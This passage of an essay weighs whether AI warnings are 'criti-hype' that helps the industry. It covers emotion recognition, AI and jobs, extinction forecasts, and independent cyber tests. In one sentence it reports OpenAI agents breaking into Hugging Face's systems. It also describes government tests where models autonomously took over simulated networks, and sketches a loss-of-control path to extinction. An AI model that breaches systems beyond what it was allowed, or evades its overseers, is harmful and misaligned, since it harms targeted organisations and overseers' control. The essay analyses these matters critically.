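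Vinsel wants researchers to begin with people's suffering, for instance from bad housing, unsafe water or stress, and only then ask what part technology plays in it. His model is Julia Ticona's research, which started from people in insecure jobs rather than from a fashionable app. She found them in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores, and slowly learned how their phones fitted into their working lives. Academics had worried that lacking digital technology harmed poor people, but Ticona's subjects showed her the harm of depending on it in a labour market designed to profit from them. In education, Selwyn thinks this approach would lead researchers to study teachers' workloads and the clumsy platforms that students struggle with every day.

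Selwyn also raises the obvious reply that researchers who watch for new threats can prevent harm before it spreads. He doubts this and suspects academics are fooling themselves if they think their scathing articles kept exam surveillance and emotion monitoring out of most classrooms.

Campaigners against emotion recognition take the opposite view. ARTICLE 19 considers it crucial to act before the technology becomes widespread. The group's report warned that if the market grew, companies could shape regulation in their own favour, according to Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity*. The AI Act gives this view some support, because its rules on emotion recognition went from a duty to inform people to a partial ban while few European employers had much money at stake. Nobody can say how much harm the ban prevented, though, because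 the products might have failed anyway.

Early study is also more compatible with Vinsel's advice than it first appears. Emotion recognition was rare in European schools, but Marda and Jakubowska were responding to reports that the authorities in Xinjiang had used it to persecute Uyghurs. A researcher who started from that suffering would have ended up studying the same technology. Vinsel and Selwyn can fairly ask anyone who studies a new product to find out and report how many people use it.

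### Doctorow on AI and jobs

Many people already feel the effects of AI at work, or fear them, and Cory Doctorow has applied the charge of criti-hype to how critics talk about this. In August 2025, in Pluralistic's *Bragging about replacing coders with AI is a sales-pitch* (2025), he argued that technology companies were firing programmers partly for show. A company that sells software to replace workers can advertise it by replacing its own, and programmers make the best advertisement because they used to be so well paid and hard to hire. (The tag on the post is "hyper-criti-hype".)

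Doctorow explained the financial side in a speech at the University of Washington that December, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025). Investors pay far more for companies they expect to grow. By his figures, Amazon was worth 36 times its yearly earnings and the retailer Target 10 times. A company that already dominates its market therefore needs a new story about growth. In the story about AI, an employer fires a worker, keeps half the salary and pays the other half to the AI company.

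Doctorow thinks the story is false but dangerous, because a salesman can persuade an employer to replace someone with an AI that can't do the job. In his example, a hospital could use AI to give a second opinion on every X-ray, so that its radiologists read 98 a day instead of 100 but miss fewer tumours. Nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in that use of AI. The salesman instead proposes that the hospital fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, save $20 million a year and pay $10 million of it to the AI company. The remaining radiologists must check the AI's work too fast to be careful, and they take the blame when it misses a tumour.

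Doctorow argues that critics who say only that AI will take radiologists' jobs support the salesman's claim that the product works. They also set radiologists against patients, who may decide that cheap scans matter more than 32,000 jobs. If critics say that the scans will get worse, both groups have a reason to object.

Doctorow considers illustrators an even clearer case. They earn so little in total that replacing all of them would barely help to pay for image generators. He thinks AI companies want artists to say in horror that a machine can do their work, because employers will welcome the news. This warning could lead to sales more directly than a warning about extinction, which no customer wants, because an employer may well want the automation that a worker fears. As with Facebook's advertisers, though, Doctorow names no customer whom the complaints persuaded to buy.

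Doctorow's argument also depends on AI being unable to do the job. He states this with few qualifications, and it has aged worst for programming, where AI has improved a great deal since he gave the speech. If a system can do the work, being good at it makes the system a greater threat to a worker's income. Doctorow accepts that mass unemployment would be a problem if AI could do people's jobs. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, a May 2026 post promoting his book on the subject, he also accepts that AI has made some people's work much better. He cares most about who controls the tool. One of his remedies is to let unions bargain with every employer in an industry at once, as Hollywood writers do, which would help workers whether or not the AI is good.

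### Protest against "AI" as one thing

Doctorow at least says which systems and jobs he means. Many protesters don't, and Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that this vagueness helps the industry. Their argument is very close to Vinsel's, though they don't use the word "criti-hype". The title comes from graffiti in Montréal, where someone had also written "AI DIE" over an advertising column. Protest posters show killer robots and surveillance cameras, along with figures for chatbots' water use.

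Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no single, clear meaning. People use it for statistical methods, particular products, whole industries and imaginary future machines, often switching between these without noticing. A protester who tells AI to die treats all of this as one powerful being with a will of its own. This view also benefits AI companies, because it makes their products seem more powerful and hides the people who decide how to build and use them.

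Their best example is about the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". But the programs that help most with climate modelling or new materials are mainly small predictive ones. Large language models, which are driving the construction of data centres, use far more energy and have done little for the climate so far. Huang's advice sounds reasonable only because "AI" refers to both kinds of program, and critics who attack "AI" in general leave that confusion in place.

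The same vagueness causes problems in law. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, while the EU and the United States emphasise its autonomy. Canada's proposed AI law failed after legal scholars pointed out that it did not define the "high impact systems" it was meant to govern. Luccioni and LaCroix prefer laws about particular uses, such as Colorado's on discrimination in automated hiring, and want governments to apply existing rules on negligence and consumer protection. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, talk of "rogue" AI drew attention away from the company's own security failures.

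The claim that laws meant to govern AI in general will necessarily fail goes too far. The EU's AI Act defines AI broadly but specifically bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. A vague category does little harm if the law's rules are precise.

They also don't measure how much protest has helped the industry's image, and some of their own evidence suggests that protest has hurt the industry. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted the construction of data centres after public opposition. Some of those protesters may well have an exaggerated idea of what AI is, but they have still held up construction that the companies badly want.

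## Does calling a warning criti-hype refute it?

A warning can help the AI industry and still be true. It is criti-hype only if it exaggerates the technology's power, so a critic who uses the label has to show the exaggeration first, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with the pause letter's claim about GPT-4. A critic who instead uses the label as the reason to disbelieve the warning is assuming that the warning exaggerates.

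Critics often point to the speaker's motives, but judging a claim false because of who makes it, or why, is the genetic fallacy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, describes a crude example in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, some people tried to discredit him as a Democratic operative. Marcus found no real evidence that he was one, but AI would be just as dangerous if he were.

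The same fallacy could be used against people who play the danger down. Yann LeCun, who helped bring the word criti-hype into the AI debate, now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, but his stake in the industry doesn't make him wrong either.

### When motive matters

A person's motive is still a fair reason to trust them less. Most people cannot examine an unreleased AI model, so they have to take somebody's word for what it can do. A patient whose surgeon earns money from each operation has good reason to want a second opinion, but not to conclude that they are healthy.

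Suppose that before hearing any warning, someone thinks there is a 5% chance AI will cause a catastrophe. If companies are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, a warning should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. If they would warn either way because it is good for business, the estimate should stay at 5%. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn when the danger is absent than when it is real. Serazio comes closest to arguing this, since he thinks the industry's sales pitch has become more frenzied as its finances have grown more precarious.

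A lack of evidence is a better reason to doubt a warning than the motive behind it. Jones complains that Coxon offered no evidence, which is a fair objection to Coxon's posts, but others have made the argument at length. Marcus presumes that Coxon relies on something like the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and criticises the book's case instead.

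Some claims are also hard to check. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), uses "deep hype" for promises set so far in an undefined future that nobody can verify them now. The paper discusses promises that AI will transform civilisation, but forecasts of extinction have a similar problem. Evan Hubinger's estimate, more than 10% within a decade, at least has a date, but the precise number makes it look easier to test than it is. If humanity survives to 2036, he could still say that his estimate was sound, because he never said extinction was the likelier outcome.

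### Warnings from outside the companies

Soares argues in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. He adds that a weaker view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. Because his argument is about the techniques, proof that Anthropic exaggerates to attract investors would not affect it.

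In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers three versions of the suspicion about motives, in which companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three "clearly false", mainly because people with no such interest give the same warnings.

Alexander's broadest evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both began warning about AI's dangers in 2023. Alexander writes that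 neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but that was true of Hinton only after he left Google.

Others have risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. A marketing campaign would not normally require the company's staff to risk or give up their own money.

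Alexander also traces the fears of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to a time before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's side was arguing with colleagues inside the company, so its warnings were not aimed at customers.

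This is good evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is justified, because people can share a mistake, and Vinsel's original complaint was that academics also gain from treating a technology as momentous. The evidence also doesn't refute Richard Seymour's argument in Jacobin, which allows for sincere warnings.

The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the idea that warnings about AI are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old, according to openparliament.ca. He thought executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but that they are also frightened of what they are a few years from building and want somebody to defuse the race.

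Marcus is more careful than most to separate whether a warning is sincere from whether it is right. He values Coxon's posts as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe and fear, because Coxon worked at both. But he does not think this experience makes Coxon an authority on how humanity might end, and he rejects the prediction that it could happen by 2030.

### What independent tests show

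Vinsel worried that people who heard the same forecast from boosters and critics would assume somebody had verified it. Somebody has now verified one important claim, that AI can break into computer networks unaided.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. The institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether an AI can take them over. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy is a much harder network. It has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take it over, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all their completed runs.

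GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

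The security company Irregular found a similar jump on different tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the same models on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and complete a whole attack.

| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
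| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Both models did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The failure at the elite level also shows that GPT-6 Astra still could not do some work in this field.

After these results, a warning that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks is not criti-hype, even if it helps OpenAI look powerful. It would still be criti-hype to warn that nothing can keep these systems out. A critic can make both claims in one article, so each has to be judged separately.

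The evidence on AI's economic effects is much less settled. In October 2026 Serazio described AI as enormously expensive, with a business model that was still speculative. Its supporters had promised far more by then, so the caution Vinsel urged on businesses in 2023 has held up well so far. That caution would be a poor guide to what the models can do, because three years of progress have made some once-frightening claims ordinary. But Vinsel did not predict that progress would stop. He asked for evidence, and there is now a good deal of it in cybersecurity.

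### From capability to extinction

An AI's ability to break into a network does not show that it will kill everyone. In the institute's test, the model attacked a target that people had given it. Extinction through loss of control would require a system to pursue harmful aims that nobody had given it, get past the people trying to stop it, and have some means of killing the whole human population.

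Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or that they are superintelligent yet, although he expects superintelligence eventually. His objection is that even if both were true and nobody could unplug the machines, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated answer, and he found the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak. This objection is better than an appeal to his opponents' motives because they can answer it by describing a plausible route to extinction.

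Cory Doctorow rejects an earlier step in the argument. In his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he argues that adding computing power to a program that guesses words will not produce a conscious being or a superintelligence, just as no horse will give birth to a locomotive. But a system can be dangerous without being conscious. A virus can be, and Doctorow, a critic of corporate power, would presumably accept that a corporation can be too, though it has no unified consciousness. His doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence is a stronger objection, but he needs evidence about those methods to support it. The companies' greed and the unreliability of today's products don't show how far the technology will improve.

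Soares and his allies also have to support their claims. Better results on hacking tests make one part of their argument more plausible, and critics can no longer simply reply that these systems can't do much. But those results don't establish that the chance of extinction is 10% or Soares's much higher figure.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

Marcus believes that talk of doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He writes that every time its proponents "scream that AI is going to kill us all", venture capitalists put in billions more. He gives no figures. Serazio notes that investment soared after the pause letter, but models also improved greatly in those years, and investors may have been paying for that. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare companies with similar technology that did and did not warn about it, or find out what investors thought.

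Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. He thinks such commercials have to make an unpopular technology acceptable. If fear sold AI to the public, one might expect companies to use it in their advertising. Fear could still work on investors, who want to know how powerful the technology will become.

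Amodei provides better evidence that safety can be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices force others to match them. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says customers sometimes respond similarly. Attracting recruits and customers through caution is different from selling a product by calling it deadly, but the caution would matter little to any who did not believe in the danger.

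In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

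The delay seems to do little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the delay also probably costs the company less than a full six-week stop would.

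Lifland is more positive about Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to help with further AI research. He estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that such automation is coming. Still, they show that a company can take a warning seriously enough to slow its own work and yet do too little to satisfy people who share its fears. Lifland's group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, whereas Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

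Critics also suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In a second essay on the subject, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous models. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

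That waiting period applies to the most capable models, so it would restrain Anthropic at least as much as its weaker rivals. Audits and resident evaluators might favor rich companies, because smaller ones would find them harder to afford. Whether the package amounts to regulatory capture depends on which companies the law covers and who would enforce it. If the package is capture, legislators should write a different law, but they would still need to know how dangerous the models are.

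### Power instead of accuracy

Some critics on the left think this argument about exaggeration is a distraction. In their essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, which makes calling something hype a technical claim. They agree that hype is common and that people should correct it. But they argue that hardly any of the problems with AI would go away if hype disappeared, because the main problem is who uses AI and for what. They include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they want critics to outgrow.

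One of their examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software surely makes mistakes, but in their view these help the government, because a system that might pick out anyone frightens everyone into silence. They think critics who complain that the software is inaccurate miss this purpose.

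Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages conflicts with Doctorow's advice to tell people that AI will do the job badly. They reply that a bad substitute can still push wages down. Cheap furniture and fast fashion took over much of their markets even though the goods soon fell apart, and cheap AI therapy or legal work could do the same. The Liberal Currents version of the essay describes workers as "the target of the threat" rather than of the advertisement, since an employer can also make them accept less merely by threatening to replace them.

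This is a serious objection to criticism that stops once it has exposed a false claim, but accuracy still matters. Workers who know their employer can't replace them have less reason to accept a pay cut, so exposing a bluff can help them. The comparison with furniture works only if the AI is good enough for customers to put up with, and somebody has to check whether it is.

Ben Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang of the University of Michigan go further in *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026). They argue that hype is harmful because it entrenches AI, rather than because it describes AI inaccurately. In their view, hype concentrates money and power in the industry, spreads the technology quickly and leaves the public little say. They therefore want critics to undermine the legitimacy of people who spread hype and organise against them, instead of focusing on teaching the public how AI works.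 Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, similarly describe AI as a project through which its funders and developers sustain networks of power and wealth.

Luccioni and LaCroix apply this kind of reasoning to fear of AI. They call the public alarm a moral panic, but an unusual one, because the people who make the technology do much to fuel it. They think the panic gives AI companies more authority over how governments regulate the technology.

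If critics define hype by whom it benefits, they don't have to prove that a warning exaggerates, so they avoid assuming the point in dispute. But a completely accurate warning could then count as criti-hype, because accurate warnings can also bring a company money and influence. People could then learn something from the charge about who gains from a warning, but not about whether they are in danger.
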